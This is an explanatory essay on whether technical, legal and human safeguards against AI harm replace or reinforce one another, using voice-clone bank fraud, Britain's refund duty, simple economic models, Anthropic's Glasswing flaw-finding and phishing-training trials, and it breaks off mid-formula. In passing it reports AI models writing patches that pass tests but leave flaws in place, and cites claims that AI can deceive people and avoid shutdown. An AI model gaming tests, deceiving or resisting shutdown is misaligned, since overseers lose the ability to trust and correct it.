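# Technical, legal and human safeguards for AI: do they replace or reinforce one another?

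## What are the three kinds of AI safeguard, and what does the question ask?

AI safeguards are measures that prevent AI from causing harm or limit the damage when it does, and they come in three kinds. A technical safeguard is a control built into an AI system or its surroundings, such as a filter on what a model will produce, a hidden mark that identifies its output as AI-generated, or isolation from the internet. A legal safeguard is a duty, ban, standard or liability rule backed by a public authority or court. A human-capacity safeguard is the knowledge, skill and attention that people use to catch AI errors and deception. When several safeguards stand between a hazard and a harm, each is called a layer.

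The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers technical safeguards and the resilience of society in separate parts. It adds that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of it into law. A further, practical question is how technical, legal and human safeguards affect one another. Government-funded AI lessons in schools, for example, may reduce the need for regulation, but they may also lead pupils to vote for more of it as adults.

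### One telephone call

Suppose a bank customer in Britain answers the phone and hears her son say he has had an accident abroad and needs £4,000 in an account she has never paid before. A fraudster has cloned his voice with AI. If she sends the money, the bank will class the loss as authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the term for transfers that customers are deceived into making themselves. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. AI's share of those losses is hard to determine. *UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* (Bacudo, 2026) quotes specialists who mention cloned voices among the newer techniques. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026) cites a 370 per cent rise in 2025–26 in reports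 to Britain's fraud-reporting agency that name AI as an enabler. That rise must depend partly on how readily victims now suspect AI.

Several technical safeguards make this fraud harder. A phone call carries two numbers, one that the recipient sees and one that networks use to identify where the call began, and a caller can alter the visible one. If the fraudster makes it match the son's mobile, the customer's screen will show the son's name. Under the guidance in Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), British networks should, from July 2027, withhold the visible number when a call from abroad displays a UK mobile number and they cannot verify the call. Ofcom, the communications regulator, also keeps a list of numbers that banks and public bodies never use for outgoing calls, so that networks can block any call displaying one.

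The bank also monitors transfers for signs of fraud and can hold a risky payment, show a warning or have a specialist ring the customer to talk her out of it, which people in the trade call "breaking the spell". The receiving bank looks for accounts that criminals use to pass money on. Engineers have also devised watermarks that cloning software could use to embed a traceable signal in synthetic speech. But Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can You Tell It's AI?* that watermarks typically have to be deployed in the system that generates the voice, and a fraudster can presumably pick a system without one.

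The legal safeguard is the bank's duty to give the money back. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains that the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the regulator to create this duty, which took effect in October 2024. The customer's bank must refund up to £85,000, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the payment bears half the cost. Her bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse the refund if she fell short of a "consumer standard of caution", for instance by disregarding a relevant warning. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* puts this more simply, saying she loses the refund only if she was grossly negligent. The duty doesn't cover payments abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

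The remaining safeguard is the customer's own suspicion, but her hearing will not help her much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) covers experiments with a commercial cloning system in which listeners took the clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) mentions a test in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone in 37 per cent of cases. Bhatti and colleagues played scam-call openings, including a bank-fraud script, to 22 people, who labelled 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly (guessing would give 50) and were often confident when wrong. The study is tiny, and it used generic AI voices rather than clones of anyone the listeners knew.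 A customer can still defeat the scam without detecting the clone if she hangs up and rings her son on his usual number.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. In Bhatti and colleagues' study, most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. A customer who distrusts every voice will hang up on her son when he really has had an accident, and on the bank's specialist trying to stop the payment. Discernment means telling reliable content from unreliable, so it includes accepting what is true.

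Human capacity takes two forms, because the public and the people who oversee AI systems need different skills. The customer belongs to the first group, and the bank analyst who decides whether to release a payment flagged by the software belongs to the second. *A Socio-technical approach to AI literacy*, a guide on the OECD's AI policy site, likewise lists the evaluation of AI-generated content and "human-in-the-loop" oversight as separate dimensions of literacy. An employer can select an analyst, train her and give her time and data. Nobody can do that with a whole population, and an essay on the LSE blog points out that education has never reached 100 per cent of people. But the analyst may come to approve whatever the software recommends, a habit known as automation bias.

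### Substitutes and complements

Two safeguards are substitutes if more of one lowers the benefit of adding to the other, and complements if it raises that benefit. The next section gives a formal version. Because these definitions concern the benefit of adding a little more, two safeguards can each be well worth having and still be substitutes. Suppose training would save ten of every hundred customers who get a call like this one. If a filter already stops half of all the resulting payments, whoever makes them, the same training saves only five, because the filter would have saved the other five anyway.

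Withholding a caller's number works differently, because the phone still rings and the customer may still answer. In Ofcom's research of February 2026, 24 per cent of phone users said they were likely to pick up a call from an unrecognised UK mobile number, and 17 per cent said the same of a withheld one. The measure removes a false reason for trust but leaves the decision to the customer. It is more useful if she finds it odd that her son's name has not come up on the screen, and also knows that a real call from abroad can arrive with the number withheld. The bank's warnings also depend on the customer, and do nothing for someone who clicks past them. Whether technical and human safeguards are substitutes therefore has no general answer, because a control that acts without the customer tends to replace her judgement, while one that informs her depends on it.

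### Effect, behaviour and politics

Someone who asks whether one safeguard "replaces" another may be asking any of three questions. The first, about effect, is whether one layer lowers the value of another if everyone goes on acting as before. The second, about behaviour, is whether the layer changes how carefully people and firms act. The third, about politics, is whether it changes the demand for other controls from voters, companies or legislators. People often treat these as one question, but they should be kept separate because a single safeguard can get a different answer to each, as Britain's refund duty does.

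In its effect on the customer, the refund is a substitute for her own caution. It reduces her loss from a successful scam from £4,000 to at most £100, though she still suffers a good deal of distress, so being careful saves her less. Caution still saves the country as a whole about as much as before, since the fraudster usually keeps the money whoever bears the loss. Frontier Economics found that the victims' banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of refundable claims. The standard of caution also gives the customer a reason to be careful, because heeding warnings protects her right to a refund.

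An economist would expect such a rule to create moral hazard, meaning that customers take less care because someone else bears the loss. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) weighed that risk when it proposed the £85,000 limit. So far the carelessness has not shown up. Firms rejected 3 per cent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sees "no indication of people being significantly less cautious". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a low rejection rate may only show how hard carelessness is to prove. Banks told Frontier Economics that they find the standard of caution hard to apply even when they believe a customer was careless. Also, only 24 per cent of consumers knew in January 2025 that the policy existed, and the rest could hardly have become careless because of it.

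The banks did change. Frontier Economics describes one firm, outside the earlier voluntary refund code, whose chief executive led a review of its fraud controls as the duty approached. The firm built new machine-learning models, began to hold risky payments and expanded customer education, and its losses were about half the forecast. In this case, a legal safeguard led to more technical and human safeguards. Across the market, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut them by more than 23 per cent. Some of that gap would probably have appeared anyway, since firms with unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average.

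Sources disagree on whether total fraud fell. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams is about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, below its 2023 level, and attributes at least part of the drop to the duty. But the duty applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group, and losses on international payments, which the duty does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, counts fraud by the date a bank closes the claim, and on that basis losses rose 19 per cent in 2025. Frontier Economics replies that many of those claims concern investment scams from before the duty, which victims can take 18 months to report. That explanation will become weaker as time passes. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports APP losses of £316 million for the first half of 2026, up 22 per cent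 on a year earlier.

The duty to reimburse scam victims led banks to call for regulation of other industries. "Only the banking sector reimburses victims," complained Ruth Ray of UK Finance in July 2026, adding that online and telecoms companies, where most scams begin, must take much greater responsibility. By November the trade body was seeking stronger obligations on technology and telecoms firms. The banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but one safeguard still raised demand for others. That demand came from the firms that pay for the safeguard, with little visible involvement from customers.

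The case applies only partly to AI. Frontier Economics' figures cover every scam of this type, with or without AI, and the duty applies to banks, which can see a payment and stop it. The maker of the cloning software cannot observe the phone call in the same way. The human safeguard may also weaken. RUSI's Arzu Abbasova warns that a fraudster may now need to fool only the AI assistant that the customer asks for help, in which case the customer's own suspicion would not protect her.

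### Two expectations about discernment

Money spent on public discernment could push the other safeguards in either direction, and each direction has a respectable argument behind it.

On the first argument, capable people need less protection and ask for less. A customer who rings her son back loses nothing, so there is nothing to refund. If enough customers do the same, this kind of fraud stops being profitable, and banks can spare everyone the delays and warnings. People with good reason to trust their own judgement also have little reason to want a regulator's instead. Viviane Reding, then the EU commissioner for information society and media, took this position in a December 2007 speech quoted on the website of the United Nations Alliance of Civilizations (UNAOC), saying that "continuous information and education is more important than regulation". Livingstone, a professor at the London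 School of Economics, opens a 2018 post by observing that governments favour literacy partly because it is far less controversial than trying to regulate the internet.

The opposing argument is that people who understand AI see its dangers and ask for more protection. Someone who learns that a familiar voice may be cloned, and that even attentive listeners are fooled, will not believe that vigilance is enough to protect her or her neighbours.

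These expectations conflict less than they seem to. A capable customer could need less protection, which is a claim about effect, and still ask for more, which is a claim about politics. The main conflict is over what she will ask for.

On that point, the surveys somewhat support the opposing argument. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. But respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, but it also depends on their trust in institutions and on how a rule is presented.

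Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) offers evidence for both sides. It polled 2,000 American adults and was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The poll included a test of what people knew about current AI capabilities. Among high scorers, 77 per cent thought the danger of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to build superhuman systems, compared with 52 per cent of low scorers, and high scorers called more strongly for regulation. But people who described themselves as advanced or expert, and people who used AI daily, were among the groups most open to unrestricted development. Knowledge of AI and familiarity with it may therefore be linked to different views on its development. The test also gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high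 score partly measured knowledge of the dangers, and its link with worry is unsurprising. These pollsters compared people who already differed and did not teach them anything, so their results don't show how a course in discernment would change the same person's demands.

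## When does improving one safeguard make another worth less, or more?

Two safeguards against AI-assisted fraud are a filter that blocks scam calls and a course that teaches people to recognise them. If x is spending on the filter, y is spending on the course, and B(x, y) is the harm they prevent together, then the benefit of one more pound for the course is the derivative ∂B/∂y. The cross-derivative, ∂²B/∂x∂y, is the rate at which that benefit changes as more spending improves the filter. The safeguards are substitutes if it is negative and complements if it is positive. If it is zero, neither affects the value of the other.

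If a better filter makes the course worth less, a better course also makes the filter worth less, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The test covers only the safeguards' effect, since it assumes that people keep behaving as before.

### When either safeguard can stop the harm

In the simplest case a scam has to get past the filter and then past the person who answers the phone:

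harm = N × a(x) × b(y) × L

N is the number of attempts, a(x) the share that the filter misses, b(y) the share of recipients who fall for a scam that reaches them, and L the loss from each successful scam. More money lowers both shares, so their derivatives a′ and b′ are negative, and the cross-derivative of the remaining harm, N × L × a′ × b′, is positive. Harm avoided is the original harm minus the remaining harm, so its cross-derivative is negative and the layers are substitutes.

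Suppose fraudsters make 1,000,000 attempts, the filter misses 10 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of the people they reach fall for the scam. That gives 20,000 victims. Training that cuts that 20 per cent to 10 per cent saves 10,000 of them. If the filter misses only 1 per cent, the same training saves 1,000.

| | Victims without training | Victims with training | Saved by training |
|---|---|---|---|
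| Filter misses 10% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Filter misses 1% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Training people also makes improving the filter worth less. As the columns show, improving the filter saves 18,000 people if nobody has had the training and 9,000 if everybody has.

The formula holds only if the scams that get through are no more convincing than the ones the filter stops. A filter that catches mainly clumsy scams lets the more convincing ones through. If half the recipients fell for the remaining 10,000 calls, there would be 5,000 victims rather than 2,000, and training that still halved the rate would prevent 2,500 of those cases. Layers that fail for the same reason also let more through than the formula predicts.

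### Dividing a fixed budget

Once the filter is good, further spending on training achieves less, but so does further spending on the filter. A good filter is therefore not enough reason to move money from training to the filter.

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to divide between x and y. It has found the best split when moving a pound from one to the other no longer reduces harm, which happens when a′ × b = a × b′. Dividing both sides by a × b gives

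a′/a = b′/b

The left side is the proportional change in the filter's misses per extra pound, and the right side is the proportional change in the share of people who fall for scams. The levels of a and b matter only insofar as they affect these proportions.

Suppose the next £1 million could either cut the filter's misses by a tenth or pay for training that cuts the share of people who fall for scams by a fifth. If the filter misses 10 per cent, spending the money on the filter saves 2,000 people and spending it on training saves 4,000. If the filter misses 1 per cent, the figures are 200 and 400. Training is then worth a tenth as much, but it is still twice as good a use of the money.

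What matters is how the filter became good. If an invention divided its misses by ten at every level of spending, a′ fell by the same factor as a, and the best split stays where it was. If the phone company got there by pouring in money until the cheap improvements ran out, the next pound now buys a smaller proportional gain, and it should probably go to training. An invention that made further improvements to the filter cheaper would argue for the filter. (All this assumes that proportional gains shrink as spending grows. If they don't, the best plan may be to put everything into one layer.)

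Substitution does affect how much to spend on safeguards in total. If each victim loses £1,000, a training programme that costs £4 million prevents £10 million of losses with the poor filter but only £1 million with the good one. With the good filter in place, a minister could reasonably cancel the programme and spend the money on hospitals. The filter's quality would be a poor reason to spend that money on improving the filter further.

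### When the attackers can give up

So far N has been fixed, but fraudsters stop calling if it doesn't pay. Suppose an attempt costs a fraudster £12 and a successful one brings in £1,000. If 2 per cent of attempts succeed, the average attempt earns £20. A filter that misses a quarter fewer scams reduces this to £15, and so does training that protects a quarter of potential victims. Either alone leaves the fraud profitable and saves 5,000 of the 20,000 victims. Together they reduce average earnings to £11.25, less than the £12 cost, so the calls stop. Once the filter has improved, the training saves all 15,000 remaining victims instead of 5,000, so here the two layers are complements.

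This depends on attempts being expensive. If voice cloning and automated calling cut the cost of an attempt to £1, the fraudsters would continue despite both improvements, and the same training would save only 3,750 people after the filter had improved. By making attacks cheap, AI may remove one of the better reasons for building several layers at once.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a similar contest between one defender and one attacker. If the defender's cost is lower relative to the potential gain than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker away. If it is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible, and the attacker still keeps trying.

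### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Unlike a filter, a warning in a banking app stops a payment only if it appears and the customer heeds it. The harm avoided is therefore a product, N × L × w(x) × h(y), where N now counts scam payments, w is the share of them that trigger a warning and h is the share of warnings that customers heed. Spending raises both w and h, and the cross-derivative is positive, so improving one makes improving the other worth more. Suppose warnings appear on half of 20,000 scam payments and one customer in ten heeds them, which stops 1,000 payments. Teaching customers, if it doubles the share who heed warnings, stops another 1,000. If the bank shows warnings on 90 per cent of these payments, the same teaching stops another 1,800, provided that the extra warnings don't make customers ignore all warnings.

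Whether improving one safeguard makes another worth more or less depends on how they combine. Varian, a Berkeley economist who was thinking about programmers and system administrators, takes three cases from Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work and illustrates them with city walls. In the *total effort* case, safety depends on the strength of one wall, which depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. In the *weakest link* case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the *best shot* case, there are several walls and safety depends only on the highest.

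In the total effort case, safety is a function P(x + y), and Varian assumes that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The cross-derivative is therefore negative, so the safeguards are substitutes. The scam filter and the training course fit this case if their misses fall exponentially with spending. When a = e^(−x) and b = e^(−y), the share of scams that succeeds is e^(−(x + y)), which depends only on the sum x + y.

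In the weakest-link case, safety depends on the weaker of the two safeguards. Improving only the stronger one achieves nothing, while improving the weaker one helps until it catches up. The safeguards are extreme complements, since each is worth improving only if the other keeps pace. In the best-shot case, safety depends on the stronger safeguard, so improving the weaker one has no effect unless it overtakes the other.

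A weakest link is easy to confuse with a set of layers. Two locked doors are layers if a burglar must get through both, and a very good lock on one makes the other less important. They are a weakest link if he can choose between them, because a better lock on the front door just leads him to use the back. Watermarks in voice-cloning software are a weakest link, since a fraudster can look for a program without one. Several laboratories searching for the same dangerous fault in an AI model are an example of best shot, if only one of them needs to find it for it to be fixed.

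Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. Cornes (2007) uses "weaker link" for cases in which the lowest contribution counts for more than the others without deciding the whole outcome, and "better shot" for cases in which the highest contribution does so.

### Finding software flaws and repairing them

In software security, for example, finding flaws and repairing them are complements, because finding a flaw protects users very little until the repair is released. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, the freely available code on which much of the internet runs, and reports flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

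Anthropic's Glasswing soon found security flaws faster than they were fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026 and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Garrity removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, which left 5,276. Of these, 217 were marked "fixed", Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and it had not yet reported the remaining 193. Garrity's own post for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since early September, while the number of fixes had grown by 15.

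The gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of its 5,087 reported flaws as patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, attributes the difference between 629 and 217 to definitions. The 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while the 217 include only flaws that the ledger marks as fixed. The article adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products at the end of its post. Anthropic had also added well over half of the ledger's entries since early September, so many maintainers had little time to respond. Still, even on Anthropic's count, only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

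In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, Anthropic says that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Six outside security firms check the findings before they go to maintainers, and by November they had reviewed 6,376, or about 17 per cent.

In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanner that sends them reports without this check. Maintainers who choose to receive these reports have to check them themselves. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

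Under these conditions, one more report to curl is worth little, and it may do harm if it takes time away from a serious flaw. It could still help if it revealed something worse than what was already in the queue, so this is closer to a weaker-link case than a strict weakest-link one. But Mythos, a better technical tool, has raised the value of human skill. An extra hour of a competent maintainer's time is worth more than it was before Mythos because thousands of possible flaws are waiting to be checked.

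The shortage is most severe in projects with the fewest people. The developer pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs, alone and as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake describes receiving 372 reports from the scanner in one email and finding no false positives. Mozilla took roughly two months, with more than 100 developers, to fix 271 flaws that Mythos found in its Firefox browser. Companies that repair their own code also move faster than volunteers. Anthropic says business customers used one of its other models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

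That last figure suggests that AI might do the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Often they blocked only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. These cases were deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. Even then, finding and repairing flaws would remain complements, though the bottleneck might move to installation, since a patch protects only the users who install it.

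These flaws are in ordinary software, but much the same is true of tests that uncover dangerous behaviour in an AI model. Such tests protect nobody until the developer changes the model, restricts it or decides against releasing it. More testing is therefore worth most where somebody has the time and authority to act on the results.

### When different people run the layers

A phone company runs the filter, a bank monitors the payments, and the customer decides how cautious to be. Each has reason to count only its own losses, so together they may not divide money between safeguards as a single planner using the formulas could.

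In Varian's model, each party gains v if the system works, and each unit of effort costs it c. When reliability depends on the parties' total effort, a party adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it gains from it. The party with the highest ratio of v to c wants the most protection and provides all of it. The others then have more protection than they would have provided for themselves, so they contribute nothing, which economists call free riding.

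In an invented example, protection fails with probability e^(−x), where x is the combined effort of a bank and a phone company. Failure would cost the bank £16 million and the phone company £2 million. A unit of effort costs the bank £2 million but the phone company only £1 million, because it can block calls before they arrive. For a small increase in effort, each firm's gain per unit is the chance of failure multiplied by its own loss. The bank therefore stops when the chance of failure is one in eight, where its gain per unit equals the £2 million cost. The phone company would have stopped at one in two, so it does nothing. A planner who counted both firms' losses would give the whole job to the phone company and reduce the chance of failure to one in eighteen. This would cost £2.9 million, compared with the £4.2 million the bank now spends on worse protection.

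Britain's banks make roughly this complaint when they point out that they refund scam victims while most scams begin on other companies' networks. The model supports their complaint only if those companies can stop scams more cheaply than the banks can. If so, a fine or liability rule that made those companies take the banks' losses into account would shift more of the prevention work to them and lower its total cost.

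Free riding can get worse when one party chooses first. If that party has visibly done nothing, it may force the next to do the whole job. Varian shows that in the total effort case, a system is never more reliable when parties choose in turn than when they choose at the same time, and it can be less reliable. AI developers usually settle their safeguards before banks, schools and users decide on theirs, so developers can leave work to others.

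When safety depends on the weakest link, each party has a better reason to contribute, because nobody else can make up for its neglect. The party that gains least from safety relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, and effort beyond that level is wasted. If the parties are identical, they can reach the best outcome without outside pressure. If their costs differ, adding parties tends to make the system less reliable, since each newcomer might be the one with the highest costs. This is discouraging for any scheme that needs every AI developer in the world to take part.

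When safeguards are substitutes, one party's effort lowers the marginal value of another's, so the other party does less. When they are complements, one party's effort gives the other a reason to do more. People seem to respond this way, at least in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn under the total effort, weakest link and best shot rules. As theory predicts, free riding was least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. They also note that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so Varian's result that every party but one contributes nothing under total effort probably overstates free riding.

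Free riding can even make an extra layer harmful. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more backup can be less reliable, as when an employer assigns two people to a task that either could do alone. Suppose one reviewer of an AI system's decisions misses 10 per cent of its errors. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and misses 40 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. The second reviewer helps only if each still misses less than about 32 per cent.

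Attackers can also free-ride on one another, but it hurts them less. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a group of defenders that is only as strong as its weakest member, facing a group of attackers that needs only one member to succeed. Some attackers may leave all the work to another member, but the attack still succeeds if that member gets through.

### Insurance and self-protection

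A right to compensation combines with care in another way, because it pays for harm instead of preventing it. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker analysed this in 1972. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) restates their distinction between *self-protection*, which lowers the probability of a loss, and *self-insurance*, which lowers its size. For example, ringing back a caller who claims to be your son is self-protection, while setting a low transfer limit on your account is self-insurance.

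Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so the argument about layers applies here too. If a limit reduces a £4,000 fraud loss to £1,000, preventing the fraud saves three quarters less. Ehrlich and Yin prove that, for a given amount of bought insurance, self-protection (making a loss less likely) and self-insurance (making it smaller) are substitutes. By the same reasoning, a spending cap on an AI agent makes close monitoring of the agent less valuable.

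*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarises the 1972 results as showing that bought insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but, surprisingly, could be a complement to self-protection. Insurance reduces the loss that the insured person would suffer, which weakens her reason to be careful. But if her premium falls when she takes care, she gains a new reason to do so.

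Suppose a trader has £5,000 and faces a 60 per cent chance of losing £4,000 of it, and precautions costing £100 would cut that chance to 50 per cent. Suppose also that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each pound matters more the poorer she is. Without insurance, she takes the precautions. If she buys full insurance at a fixed premium, she drops them because they no longer save her anything, so insurance and care are substitutes here.

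If the precautions cost £300, she refuses them when she has no insurance, even though they would reduce her expected loss by £400. She would have to pay whether or not they worked, and if the loss happened anyway, she would be left with £700 instead of £1,000, when money matters most to her. Suppose an insurer offers full cover at a premium equal to her expected loss, and can check whether she has taken the precautions. The premium is £2,400 without them and £2,000 with them, so paying £300 for them leaves her £100 better off. She takes the precautions only because she has insurance, so the two are complements.

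Whether insurance encourages or discourages people's own precautions depends on whether the insurer can observe those precautions and reward them. Ehrlich and Yin think this is rather unlikely under ordinary American health policies, which charge everyone in a pool according to the pool's average risk. They warn that making such insurance compulsory can reduce people's efforts to protect themselves.

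The other half of the 1972 result, that reducing one's own losses and buying insurance are substitutes, now has an exception. Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, find that the two can be complements when accidents vary in size. This may happen if a person's own measures do little about large losses and the insurer charges well above its expected payouts. Losses from AI range from a wrong invoice to the failure of a power grid, so a firm might sensibly handle the small ones itself and insure against the large ones.

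Britain's refund duty for scam victims works more like the fixed premium. Customers pay no charge that depends on how careful they are, and a customer who always rings back gets no better terms than one who only just meets the standard of caution.

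## How much protection does training people buy?

Governments and firms can relax other controls considerably if a course halves the share of people who fall for a scam, but not if it cuts that share by only a tenth. The best measurements come from phishing (emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password), because many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff and count how many click.

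### A trial in a hospital

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital group, through eight months of such tests in 2023. Each month, every employee received one of ten fake emails. The hospital had randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. In the control group, clicking the link led to an error page. In the other four, it opened a lesson, which was either a static page or a set of questions, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled the employee.

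Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with about 12 per cent of the groups that got lessons, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the choice of email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers estimated that the lessons reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in a trial this large, but the wording of the email mattered far more. Under 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, compared with 31 per cent for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. The hospital also requires an annual security course, but how recently staff had taken it made no detectable difference.

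The training imagined earlier, which halved the share of people who fall for a scam, saved 10,000 of 20,000 victims. Training that cut the share by a tenth would save 2,000. The value of that smaller gain depends on the attack. If each victim loses her own money, every avoided mistake prevents a loss. But if an attacker needs only one stolen password to get into a hospital's network, the hospital is hardly safer when 120 people in a thousand click than when 138 do.

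The trial may understate what training can do. Everyone in the control group had to take the yearly course, and the error page may have made some of them suspicious, so the result measures only what the lessons added to existing training. Ho and colleagues also counted clicks, and some people who click would stop before typing a password. On the other hand, the emails were a vendor's templates, and an attacker with a good language model could send every employee an email at least as plausible as the vacation notice. That could easily outweigh the benefit of the lessons.

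One reason for the small effect is that people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. This kind of training also reaches only those who click, typically a tenth of the staff in any one test, even though hundreds of people who avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth.

### Who finishes the lesson?

One much better result may reflect who finished the training rather than what it taught. Among employees whose clicks opened an interactive lesson, those who had completed one were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than those who hadn't. But the hospital randomised who received a lesson, not who finished it, and people who finish security lessons are probably more careful to begin with. Suppose the lessons teach nothing, careful employees click on 8 per cent of fake emails and everyone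 else clicks on 10 per cent. If only the careful employees finish, they will still click 20 per cent less often than the rest.

Ho and colleagues reply that if selection explained the whole gap, people who finished the static page should also have done better later, and they didn't. This argument has some force, but the two kinds of lesson select people differently. Anyone can finish the static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, whereas finishing the interactive one requires answering every question, which fewer people did. Ho and colleagues leave the matter open. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), an analysis of data from phishing tests, warns more generally that such data mix lasting differences between people with real changes in their behaviour, and that who receives the training depends on who fails the tests.

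Even at face value, the 19 per cent improvement is modest. If every employee improved by that much, more than a quarter of recipients would still fall for the vacation notice.

Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money will probably get a better return from technical countermeasures than from training. They suggest hardware devices that confirm a login, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. They did not test either measure against the lessons, so this is their judgement, not a trial result. It is reasonable, because both measures can protect an employee who believes a phishing email. But neither would help a mother who hears her son's cloned voice ask for £4,000, because she logs in to her real bank and makes the payment herself.

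### A lesson or a reminder?

A phishing exercise teaches people something, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and makes them worry about failing again. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate these effects at a large Swiss company, which sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks in 2021. Some of the people who entered their login details saw a lesson at once. Others got no lesson but an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. A control group got no feedback.

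Among control-group members who fell for at least one email, 7.9 per cent went on to fall for all three. The figure was 0.7 per cent for people who got the lesson and 1.5 per cent for people who got the warning. The difference between lesson and warning was not statistically significant, and people who got the warning clicked on fewer links than those who got the lesson. Lain and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to the reminder rather than the content. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said the lessons told them little they didn't know.

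These percentages represent very few people, because 7.9 per cent of that control group is ten employees and 0.7 per cent of the lesson group is one. The warning also included a threat and went to the manager, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of a friendly reminder from the effect of fearing the manager. Still, the result is consistent with the hospital's, where a small benefit appeared although hardly anyone read the material.

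If this sort of training works mainly by reminding people, it has to be repeated regularly and builds little lasting skill. Lain and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the effect of an exercise lasted between 10 and 30 days. Compulsory lessons for people who had failed twice brought no significant improvement, and neither did a box of chocolates for anyone who reported a fake email. Some interviewees thought the lesson page meant that the IT department had stopped a real attack, which could give them a false sense of security.

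### One person who raises the alarm

The case for training staff is stronger if some of them report suspicious emails as well as avoiding them. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, but they cite earlier research suggesting that a minority of employees report mass phishing quickly enough to help protect everyone else. Reporting is a best-shot safeguard, since one quick report can be enough for the IT department to remove the email from every inbox.

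If each of n recipients independently has a probability r of reporting promptly, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

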